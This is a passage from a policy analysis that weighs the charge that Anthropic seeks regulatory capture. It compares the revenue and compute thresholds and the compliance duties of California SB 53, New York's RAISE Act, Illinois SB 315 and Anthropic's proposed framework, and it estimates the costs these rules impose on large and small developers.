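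The researchers counted 249 instances of the mechanisms. Forty-nine articles also contained arguments that, in their view, served to justify capture, and the most common were arguments against regulation. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness. Sacks accuses Anthropic of exploiting the argument that AI is so dangerous that the government must control it, but that was not among the 11 recurring arguments. The complaint that rules are unclear or fragmented, which resembles Amodei's objection to a patchwork of state laws, was among them and appeared in seven articles.

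This does not rule out AI companies seeking strict rules for their own advantage. Researchers who expect capture to mean deregulation may not mark a call for regulation as a justification of capture. The articles also predate SB 53, and the study groups Anthropic with Meta, Google and others as "Big AI" without separating their conduct. The articles were also hard to code. Before discussion, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the study's 249 instances are grounds for suspicion, and most would need further evidence of intent and of harm to the public to establish capture.

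Both studies nevertheless found that capture in AI policy mostly involves companies trying to avoid or loosen rules. Entry-barrier capture, the accusation against Anthropic, is less typical. It therefore needs specific evidence, since the industry's general record offers little support for it.

### The premises of the charge

Sacks accuses Anthropic of entry-barrier capture, a charge that depends on all five premises below. The first two come from Stigler's theory, and the other three adapt Carpenter and Moss's standard to a single company. The opposite charge, that Anthropic weakens the rules that bind it, depends only on premises 3, 4 and 5, because a company can profit from a light rule even when its competitors profit just as much.

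1. Unequal burden. The rules that Anthropic supports cost smaller or newer developers more, in proportion to their size, than they cost Anthropic. If a law exempts those developers, the critic has to show that the burden reaches them indirectly or stops them from growing past the exemption.
2. Competitive gain. The difference in burden is large enough to bring Anthropic business or investment that it would otherwise have lost to competitors. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs, and it pays only if the gain exceeds what the company spends on obeying the same rule.
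3. Influence on the outcome. Anthropic's advocacy changed what legislators enacted or what regulators did. A law that would have passed in the same form without the company does not count, and neither does a proposal that failed.
4. Intent. Anthropic sought the rule for its own advantage and knew that it was pushing policy away from the public interest. Internal documents would be the best evidence. Failing those, a critic could look for positions that make commercial sense but do nothing for safety.
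5. Departure from the public interest. The resulting rule serves the public worse than a stated alternative, which may be no rule at all or a stronger rule that the legislature could realistically have passed.

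## The size thresholds and the companies they cover

Which developers an AI law covers depends as much on how it combines its computation and money thresholds as on the figures themselves. A law that joins the thresholds with "and" covers only developers that exceed both, while one that uses "or" also covers developers that exceed just one.

### The tests in the bills and in Anthropic's proposals

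SB 1047's thresholds depended only on the model. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations and cost more than $100 million. It had no revenue threshold, so it could have applied to a company with no customers.

SB 53 kept the computing threshold but replaced the model's cost with the company's revenue. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner.

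Amodei's statement that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million is true of most of the law but not all of it. A smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must still publish a short notice with each new model, report serious safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. The civil penalties for breaking the publication and reporting rules apply only to large developers, so those rules are hard to enforce against smaller ones.

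New York's RAISE Act, as first enacted, applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. An amendment then replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. The revenue test helped laboratories that spend heavily on training but sell little, because they could be large developers under the original act but stay in the lower tier under the amended one until their revenue passes $500 million.

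Illinois followed the same pattern in SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three state laws and finds the same 10^26 FLOP threshold in each, with a revenue test only for large developers. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* puts the Illinois revenue threshold at $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as similar enough to form a de facto national standard, since a frontier developer will do business in all three states.

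Massachusetts may depart from that standard. An earlier bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 2630*, used California's test, but in 2026 Representative Cusack of Braintree proposed a different test in the Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*. It keeps the 10^26 FLOP line but treats a developer as large if, in the preceding year, it had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. In July the state senate attached AI rules to an economic development bill and sent the bill to negotiations with the House (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The proposal was still pending in August, when Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026) described it as an attempt at the strictest state safeguards in the country.

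The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft that two House members released in 2026, keeps the states' two tiers. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that, unlike the states' lower tier, the draft's lower tier starts at $50 million in revenue, which favours small companies.

*The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (Anthropic, July 2025) suggested, as examples, that lawmakers might draw the line at annual revenue of about $100 million, or at research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year. It also mentioned computing power as a criterion but gave no figure, and Anthropic invited startups to suggest thresholds. The revenue threshold that California enacted that September was five times Anthropic's example. So Anthropic did propose an exemption early, as Amodei says, but the one in the law is considerably more generous to small companies.

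The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published the following June, would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, provided that their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual budget for AI research and development exceeds $1 billion. It uses the same revenue threshold as the state laws but a tenth of their computing threshold. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act also uses 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for stricter duties.

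| Text | Computation used in training | Money | How the tests join |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Training cost over $100 million | And |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315, lower tier | Over 10^26 FLOP | No test | Computation alone |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315, large developers | Over 10^26 FLOP | Company revenue over $500 million | And |
| Massachusetts House amendment, large developers | Over 10^26 FLOP | AI revenue over $500 million, or AI research over $1 billion | And; either money test is enough |
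| Great American AI Act draft, lower tier | Over 10^26 FLOP | Company revenue over $50 million | And |
| Anthropic's examples, July 2025 | No figure | Revenue about $100 million, or research or capital spending about $1 billion | Or, between the money tests |
| Advanced AI Framework, June 2026 | Over 10^25 FLOP | AI revenue over $500 million, or AI research over $1 billion | And; either money test is enough |

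### The companies over the line

New York's law requires the state to publish the names of the large frontier developers that register, but the law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders have to work out who is covered from company accounts and estimates of training runs, whose size most developers keep secret.

Anthropic and OpenAI are the clearest cases. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* describes the companies under SB 315 as those developing advanced models "such as ChatGPT and Claude". Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about nine times the threshold, but its 2024 revenue was below the threshold, so Anthropic would have been in the lower tier if SB 53 had been in force in 2025. When the company endorsed the bill in September 2025, its sales were growing so fast that it could expect to be a large developer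 from the law's first day, so it was not asking for a rule that would spare it.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon far exceed the revenue threshold because the state laws count all of a company's revenue, including advertising and retail sales. Under the affiliate rule, a company like xAI would have to add SpaceX's revenue to its own because Elon Musk controls both. The companies competing at the frontier have probably each trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, but this is harder to establish because outsiders mostly rely on estimates.

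Anthropic's framework and the Massachusetts amendment count only revenue from AI, but neither defines what qualifies. Meta could argue that its advertising income doesn't qualify, even though AI selects the advertisements. The alternative test, based on research spending, makes that argument less useful, because a company competing at the frontier will probably spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

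Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and the French developer Mistral are among the companies that could soon cross a size threshold. All three have raised billions of dollars, but their revenue is far below Anthropic's or OpenAI's, according to Maxwell Zeff's July 2026 newsletter for WIRED. A rule based on research spending could cover them well before one based on revenue.

### Three invented companies

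The differences between the texts are easier to see with examples. All revenue in these examples comes from AI.

- A startup has revenue of $20 million, spends $15 million a year on research, and used 10^24 FLOP to train its largest model.
- A well-funded laboratory also has revenue of $20 million, but it spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research and used 3 × 10^25 FLOP.
- A growing company had revenue of $450 million last year and will reach $600 million this year. It spends $700 million a year on research, and its largest model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and cost $150 million to train.

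| Text | Startup | Laboratory | Growing company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, whatever its revenue |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | Not covered | Not covered | Lower tier this year, large developer next year |
| Massachusetts House amendment | Not covered | Not covered | Lower tier this year, large developer next year |
| Great American AI Act draft | Not covered | Not covered | Lower tier, then large developer |
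| Anthropic's examples, July 2025 | Not covered | Covered through research spending | Covered already, at $450 million |
| Advanced AI Framework | Not covered | Covered through research spending | Covered once annual AI revenue passes $500 million |

The startup falls far below every threshold. It would need 25 times its present revenue and 100 times its present computation to become a large developer in California. It would need 25 times the revenue and ten times the computation to come under the Advanced AI Framework through revenue.

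The laboratory's position is much less stable. If its next model takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and its revenue stays at $20 million, it enters the lower tier in California, New York and Illinois. Under the Massachusetts amendment, it immediately becomes a large developer because of its research budget. Under the Great American AI Act draft, it still has no frontier-developer duties because it earns less than $50 million. Anthropic's framework would have covered it before it trained the new model.

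Anthropic's proposal would therefore cover well-funded challengers earlier than any of the three state laws Anthropic supported. This is sound on safety grounds, because a model is no less dangerous when its developer has few customers. But these challengers are also Anthropic's most plausible future competitors, so a critic looking for a self-serving rule should examine the research-spending test, which Sacks's complaint about the "startup ecosystem" does not address.

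### Whether a startup could meet the threshold

When Zeff asked about the effect on startups, Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of US state and local government relations, replied that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million in annual revenue. Zeff answered that a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital, and that a few promising startups could reach the threshold soon. He named the three mentioned above and noted that they are potential competitors of Anthropic.

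Both men have a point, because they use "startup" to mean different companies. Nearly all startups build products on other companies' models or train small ones, and no text discussed here classifies them as large developers. But Fernandez is wrong about the few startups that train frontier models. Anthropic passed $500 million in 2025, four years after its founding, and a successful challenger would hope to do the same.

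Zeff thought Anthropic could make a better argument, that any company big enough to build a powerful model should follow the same rules because the risks are the same. Anthropic would then be dropping the claim that no startup would have to comply and defending the coverage of a few. The argument also fits the framework, which expressly includes companies with large research budgets and little revenue.

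Amodei's defence was more careful than Fernandez's. According to Kahn, the exemptions he cited in August 2026 depend on revenue, training spending or how advanced a model is, and the bills do contain exemptions of this kind. But these exemptions do not prove that smaller competitors gain an advantage, because a laboratory can be much smaller than Anthropic and still be covered. The burden on such a laboratory depends on the duties the bills impose.

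### Whether the lines will hold

Legislators can narrow an exemption after a law passes, and SB 53's findings allow for this. They state that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Another Illinois bill contains the same finding. A startup founder could reasonably read this finding as notice that the exemption is temporary.

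SB 53 nevertheless makes the change hard to carry out quietly. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. In its reviews, it must keep the upper tier aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers" and prefer tests that a company can apply to itself before it starts training. As models grow, the department is as likely to recommend raising the computing threshold under these requirements as lowering it. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements by rule, but the state's act does not expressly let it rewrite the size definitions. Starting in 2028, the regulator must report each year on any changes it recommends to the act.

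Anthropic's framework would leave more to an agency. It proposes that a government body review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, with advice from industry, academics and civil society. It also proposes safeguards against excessive discretion, but does not specify whether the agency could change the criteria itself or would have to ask Congress. If the agency could lower the thresholds alone, the companies it already regulates could use each review to argue for covering their challengers, as Stigler would have expected them to do.

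Inflation lowers the real value of a fixed dollar threshold without a vote. After ten years of 3 per cent inflation, $500 million would buy what about $372 million buys today. The framework adjusts its revenue figure for inflation but not its $1 billion research figure. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act adjust neither tier automatically, although their annual reviews give legislators a chance to do so. The effect is small for a company whose revenue can grow tenfold in a year.

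#### Cheaper computing

A fixed computing threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $3 million in ten years. A law with only a computing test would then cover companies that nobody now thinks of as frontier developers.

Adding a financial test to the computing threshold prevents most of this. Cheap computing alone could bring our invented startup into the lower tier of the state laws, but the company would stay out of the upper tier until it earned more than $500 million. Under the Advanced AI Framework, it would have no duties as a covered developer. SB 1047 would have protected it similarly, because the bill would not have covered a run above 10^26 FLOP that cost less than $100 million.

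When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned instead that some powerful models might fall below the 10^26 FLOP threshold, which it called "an acceptable starting point." That concern led to the lower figure in the framework. The framework adds that dangerous models may need less computation over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

A capability threshold could undo the protection for small companies. If it replaced only the computing test, a small developer with a very capable model would remain exempt because of its low revenue and research budget, but if it replaced the money tests too, that developer would come under the full rules. The framework does not specify which tests it would replace. Fernandez told Zeff that models should come under the state rules when their capabilities "rise to a certain level", which sounds closer to replacing both kinds of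 test. Based on Anthropic's own documents, a capability threshold is the most plausible way for the exemption to narrow later.

#### Companies that build on covered models

These definitions do not cover a startup that only pays to use Claude or ChatGPT, because it has not trained a model. It is less clear whether they cover a startup that adapts someone else's model. SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training that adjusts an existing model). Read alone, that rule might make anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model a frontier developer.

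The definition of the developer supports the opposite reading. It refers to a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, which more naturally means that the startup counts only the computation it used itself. If it used 10^23 FLOP to adapt a published model, it would be at a thousandth of the threshold.

New York's original act came closer to covering such companies. Its definition of frontier models included some made by distillation, which is training a model on a larger model's outputs, if the computing cost was above $5 million. But a company counted as a large developer only if it had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so few small firms would have qualified. The amended definition leaves out distillation.

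The Advanced AI Framework is less precise because it covers companies that "develop" models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP but does not specify whether adapting a model counts as developing it. A company that earned $600 million from a coding product built on an adapted open-weight model might therefore be covered, even if it had never trained a large model from scratch. A small startup would still be exempt because it would not meet the financial thresholds.

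One proposed duty would apply to companies of any size. The framework would require outside evaluators, and any third party with privileged or early access to a covered model that it could misuse, to maintain security suited to that access. A small company that tested an unreleased model with reduced safeguards would have to comply. The duty applies to a narrow group because of its access, but it is an exception to the claim that the framework does not affect small companies.

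#### Staying small

Any threshold gives companies near it a reason to stop growing. Under SB 53, a developer with $499 million in revenue last year has light duties, while one with $501 million has the full set. Economists call this jump a notch. A company can avoid it by turning away sales, delaying growth or training its next model just below 10^26 FLOP.

Lawmakers have made some of these manoeuvres difficult. Counting affiliates stops a company from avoiding the revenue threshold by dividing its revenue among subsidiaries, and counting later fine-tuning stops it from avoiding the compute threshold by splitting one large training run into an original model and a series of upgrades. Delays also make the new obligations less abrupt. Because SB 53 uses the preceding year's revenue, a company that passes $500 million in March does not become a large developer until the following January. The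 Massachusetts House amendment would delay outside audits and evaluations until at least 90 days after a company first qualifies, and a senate amendment, Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would allow 180 days.

A company trying to catch Anthropic would find it expensive to avoid the rules by holding down revenue. Anthropic's own revenue grew almost twelvefold in the year it crossed the revenue threshold. Stopping a training run slightly short of the computing threshold would be cheaper and hard for outsiders to detect. That matters most where computation alone triggers a duty, as in the lower tier of the state laws, but the developer would escape only light duties there. A developer already above $500 million in revenue would gain much more by staying under 10^26 FLOP, but it would have to accept a limit on its models that its largest competitors do not face.

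## What the rules cost Anthropic and its rivals

The duties these laws impose are mostly light, which is the usual defence of them. But a company can still profit from a cheap rule if the rule costs its competitors more.

### The duties, from lightest to heaviest

SB 53 mainly requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it takes, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The company must review the plan every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain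 the change.

The company largely decides what goes into the plan. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company with weak precautions could therefore comply by describing them, though this would do some harm to its reputation.

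Most of the other duties require reporting. With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and any role outside evaluators played. A system card, the technical document that laboratories usually release with a model, is enough if it contains the same information. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state a summary of how it has assessed the risks from internal use. It has 15 days to report a serious safety incident, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of being killed or seriously injured. It may not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers, and it must give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

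New York's amended RAISE Act requires the same plans and reports but creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to supervise them, as Morrison Foerster explains. Large developers will have to pay a share of the office's costs, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

Illinois was the first of the three states to require outside audits, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two. Under SB 315, officially the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, though the company may forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor reports any material departures from the act's requirements, including the duty to follow the company's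 own plan, and assesses the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

This audit checks whether a company follows its own plan, so a company that faithfully followed a weak plan could pass. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the federal discussion draft from the House would require audits twice a year by federally licensed organisations, which would also judge whether the company's precautions are adequate. Those provisions would expire after three years.

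Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework is more demanding than any of the state laws in most respects. Covered developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, detailed enough for an outsider to follow most of the reasoning. Within six months of enactment, they would have to engage an independent evaluator, who would form a separate view of the risks and publish any disagreement. They would also have to maintain a security programme against both outside attackers and their own staff, test it with simulated attacks, and tell the government what kinds of weakness they found. These security requirements fill a gap in Anthropic's 2025 proposal, which was the only one of the nine texts compared in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* to have no security measures, an omission the paper called surprising.

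The exception is the deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois allows 72 hours, while Anthropic proposes 15 days, the same extension it requested from California in 2024. But Anthropic's definition of an incident is broader. It would include the theft of a model's parameters even if nobody was harmed, whereas California and Illinois count such a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

| Duty | SB 53 | SB 315 | Advanced AI Framework |
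|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish, follow and review yearly | Same | Publish and follow; certify compliance yearly |
| Regular reports | With each new model; quarterly summaries of internal risks | Same | With each materially more capable model; risk report every six months |
| Serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Outside check | Disclose whether there was one | Yearly audit from 2028 | Regular independent assessment of the risks |
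| Security | Describe the measures | Describe the measures | Maintain a full programme and test it |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No figure; rises with repetition and global revenue |

Anthropic's proposed penalties give some reason to doubt that it plans to hurt small rivals. A flat maximum of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that has just crossed the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for Anthropic. Anthropic proposes a penalty that scales with global revenue, so each company would pay the same share and Anthropic would pay more than a smaller competitor.

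### What compliance costs

No reliable figure exists for what any of these laws costs a developer. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) is the nearest official estimate, but it counts only what the state would spend. California's Department of Justice expected to need $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. Another agency wanted $2.5 million to plan a public computing cluster, which is unrelated to supervising Anthropic.

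Even as an estimate of state costs, the analysis is out of date. It covered the July 2025 version of the bill, under which the department would have received incident reports and, from 2030, summaries of yearly audits. Legislators later redirected the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services and dropped the audit requirement.

In Illinois, large developers pay for administering the law, each contributing a "pro rata" share. The act does not specify whether the shares are equal or based on revenue. If Illinois spent $2 million a year, as California's department does, and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000. An equal split is the less favourable reading for a company at the revenue threshold, but its share would be only 0.08 per cent of its revenue.

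The price of an audit is harder to estimate because the market for these audits barely exists. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the audit requirement dropped from SB 53 was to start only in 2030, to give auditors time to become established. Illinois lawmakers allowed less time. Representative Didech, the House sponsor of SB 315, said that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could already do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. TechNet, an industry lobbying group, objected that auditors would make highly subjective decisions without national standards.

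Anthropic, the state's emergency agency, Senate Republicans and the advocacy group Secure AI were among those whose requests shaped the final audit provisions. According to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, the amendments clarified who may conduct an audit and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. The delay helps every covered company, but the rule on qualifications could affect them less evenly. An auditor now needs experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, and few firms have it. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google book most of those firms once audits begin, a newly covered company may have to pay more or wait longer.

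The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act has no cost estimate for the models that Anthropic and its rivals train, because the EU added its rules for general-purpose models during later negotiations. Its figures are for products such as software for screening job applicants. Based on the working time that each requirement would add, the assessment put compliance at about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to build. Outside verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500.

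The remaining evidence is indirect. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* called SB 315 "not a particularly burdensome bill", partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it and so presumably did not expect compliance to be onerous. This is a fair inference, but only about the burden those two companies expect to face.

### When a costly rule pays

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a firm can gain from a measure that raises costs across its industry. In the paper's model, a dominant firm competes with smaller ones. If the smaller firms' costs rise, they produce less and charge more, and some of their customers move to the dominant firm, which can also raise its own price. The dominant firm gains if the price its customers will pay rises by more than its own average cost.

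A firm can gain as soon as rules raise its rivals' costs, even if those rivals stay in the market. Under older theories of predatory pricing, a firm had to lose money until its rivals went bankrupt and then hope to recover the loss.

For a yearly compliance cost, and ignoring any price increase, the condition is simple:

m · D > c

D is the yearly sales that the rule shifts from competitors to the firm. The margin m is the share of each extra dollar of sales that the firm keeps after paying to serve the new customers. The cost c is what the rule adds to the firm's own spending.

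Suppose that compliance costs every covered company $10 million a year, which is probably a high estimate for a law like SB 53. That would pay for forty positions at the rate California's Department of Justice expected to pay for eight. It would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and about 0.015 per cent for one with $65 billion. Anthropic's run rate was already above $65 billion by the end of October 2026.

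If the larger company keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it needs $25 million in diverted sales to recover its $10 million. That is less than 0.04 per cent of its revenue. It could also recover the cost by charging existing customers 0.015 per cent more, if none of them left.

The light burden cited by Anthropic's defenders is thus compatible with the charge. The less a rule costs a company, the fewer diverted sales the company needs to profit from it. Only added spending counts as a cost, so a company that already does most of what the rule requires needs fewer still. If Anthropic would have spent $8 million of the $10 million anyway, its added cost is $2 million, and $5 million in diverted sales would cover it.

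The exemptions weaken the charge much more. A competitor that the law doesn't cover has no new costs, so it has no reason to raise its prices or cut its output, and Anthropic takes no sales from it. For Google or Meta, $10 million is as insignificant as it is for Anthropic. Any diverted sales would therefore have to come mainly from the few companies that have recently crossed the threshold.

Compliance would cost the invented company from the last section whose revenue reaches $600 million about 1.7 per cent of that revenue. If a third of the customers it lost went to Anthropic and the rest to OpenAI and Google, it would have to lose $75 million in sales, an eighth of its revenue, before Anthropic broke even. The compliance cost is unlikely to cause a loss that large. Writing reports is also a fixed cost, so it doesn't raise the cost of serving one more customer. A company that pays it has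 less money left for research but little reason to raise its prices.

A critic could answer that Anthropic cares less about this year's sales than about a future rival. Suppose a successful challenger would take $5 billion a year in sales from Anthropic, or $2 billion in profit at the same margin. A rule that cut the chance of such a challenger by half a percentage point would be worth $10 million a year on average. An effect that small would be almost impossible to detect from outside, so this version of the charge is hard to support or refute.

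The argument that compliance costs would deter new competitors is weakest in assuming that investors would withdraw because of them. A hypothetical laboratory with $20 million in revenue and a research budget of $1.2 billion would come under Anthropic's federal framework because of that budget. Compliance at $10 million would take half its revenue but add only 0.8 per cent to its research spending. An investor prepared to finance the laboratory would probably not withdraw over that, but might well withdraw over a long delay to a release. Anthropic's framework would let a jurisdiction give an agency the power to stop further releases until a developer corrects its violations, so critics have a stronger argument in the time such corrections take than in the cost of the paperwork.

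### Privacy law and toy safety

Evidence from other industries suggests that rules can favour large firms by more than this arithmetic implies. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and covers companies of nearly every size. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics on more than 27,000 leading websites. A week after the law took effect, the sites used 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Services owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share.

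The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators scrutinised most. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, it estimated that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave the store. The number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

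Neither study is about a law like SB 53. The GDPR covered an app developer with a handful of users just as it covered Google, whereas SB 53 spares small developers most of its duties. More worryingly, the websites abandoned small suppliers. Something similar could happen with AI if a bank or hospital asked every supplier for the safety plan and audit report that the law requires only of large ones. An exempt developer would then have to pay for them or lose the sale. The charge of shutting out competitors depends on the burden reaching companies below the thresholds, but nobody making the charge has produced evidence that it reaches them this way. The first Illinois audits are not due until 2028.

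Mattel and other large toymakers in the United States supported mandatory safety testing. In 2007 Mattel recalled millions of toys, some of them because of lead paint. The following year Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which tightened the limits on lead and required independent laboratories to test children's products. The Handmade Toy Alliance, a group of small producers, complained that laboratories were charging as much as $4,000 to test each toy design. That fee adds less than half a cent per toy for a company that makes a million, and $20 per toy for a workshop that makes 200.

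In 2009 the Consumer Product Safety Commission let Mattel do the required tests in some of its own laboratories. The law allowed this if a company could show that its laboratory was protected from undue influence, and only a large manufacturer was likely to have one. In 2011 Congress excused small producers, those with no more than $1 million in revenue, from some of the third-party tests for products made in batches of up to 7,500. They still had to have paint tested for lead.

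The toy law is a fairly close example of what Anthropic is suspected of. A large company with a recent safety problem supported a rule that was much harder on small firms, then got permission to do its own checks. But the law hurt small firms largely because every company had to pay a cost for each product, and Congress fixed part of that with the kind of exemption that SB 53 had from the start. The law also kept lead away from children, and anyone who calls it capture has to weigh that public benefit.

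### Turning Anthropic's habits into law

Anthropic already did much of what SB 53 requires. It had published a safety policy and released detailed system cards with its models. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (Anthropic, 2025) describes much of the company's legal compliance plan as an evolution of practices it had followed for years.

Anthropic also argues that a law requiring what it already does would stop developers, including Anthropic itself, from quietly abandoning those practices when models become more capable or competition gets fiercer. A laboratory that spends money on testing may lose ground to one that doesn't, and each has a reason to cut back if it expects the others to. A common rule removes that reason, and it serves the public even if it also suits the laboratory that was spending the most.

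SB 53 binds Anthropic less tightly than this suggests. The company has a compliance framework, which the law requires it to follow, and an older Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. The law bars Anthropic from making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in the voluntary policy, but doesn't require it to follow that policy. Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop, which it has since dropped, was in the voluntary policy. The company can drop even a promise in the compliance framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore prevents Anthropic from abandoning those promises quietly, as the company claimed, but still lets it abandon them openly.

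Whether SB 53 sets a common standard or imposes Anthropic's practices on its rivals depends on how much the rivals were already doing. The legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks, though their reporting was inconsistent. CSIS counts 20 companies that signed voluntary commitments of this kind at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It also finds that stricter state bills have failed while those resembling industry practice have passed, so a successful law would probably have resembled what the leading laboratories already did, whether or not Anthropic had lobbied for it.

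But the laboratories were not equally prepared. CSIS cites a 2025 safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological or cyber terrorism. Another scorecard, on how well companies had kept the Seoul commitments, gave Anthropic a B minus and the other leading laboratories C or worse. Both come from groups that want stricter rules, and both grade companies partly on what the companies choose to disclose. If they are roughly right, Anthropic's competitors had more work to do to comply.

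The extra work under SB 53 is mostly writing, because a company can describe whatever testing it does. The Advanced AI Framework would require a company to test its models for all four listed risks and publish a summary of the results, so a laboratory that had neglected this would face real new costs. The laggards in such rankings are mainly large companies that can afford it. The rule is also meant to make them test dangerous models, and a cost that a company faces because it skipped a worthwhile precaution is a poor example of capture. The case against Anthropic would be stronger if its framework required something expensive that Anthropic already does and that doesn't improve safety, but none of the main duties obviously fits that description.

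### Audits and liability

In a September 2026 Townhall column, the conservative commentator Erick Erickson argued that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit and a startup cannot, while liability grows with what a product does. A company seeking an advantage would therefore ask for audits and keep quiet about liability, as he said Amodei's essay that month did. Erickson disclosed that he had asked Claude to assemble the case and had made only a few edits to what it wrote. Its origin in Anthropic's own model gives the argument no extra authority, but the logic is sound as far as it goes.

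Suppose audits cost every covered company $10 million a year, while stricter liability costs each one 0.1 per cent of its revenue in damages and insurance. The company with $500 million in revenue would pay $500,000 for liability, so it would prefer liability to audits. The company with $65 billion would pay $65 million for liability, so it would prefer audits.

The difference widens after a catastrophe. A company can't pay out more than it owns, which the legal economist Steven Shavell (1986) called the judgment-proof problem. If a model did $5 billion in damage, a small developer would go bankrupt with most of the claims unpaid, while Anthropic could pay in full. Large developers thus have more to fear from liability. But liability alone gives a company that could never pay for the damage too little incentive to prevent it, so adding audits makes more sense for those companies.

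The cost of an audit also depends partly on the company's size. Assessing internal controls takes longer at a company with thousands of employees and many models than at one with a few hundred people and a single model. The price probably rises more slowly than revenue, which is enough for the objection to hold among covered companies, but not for the startups in the column, which SB 315 doesn't require to be audited.

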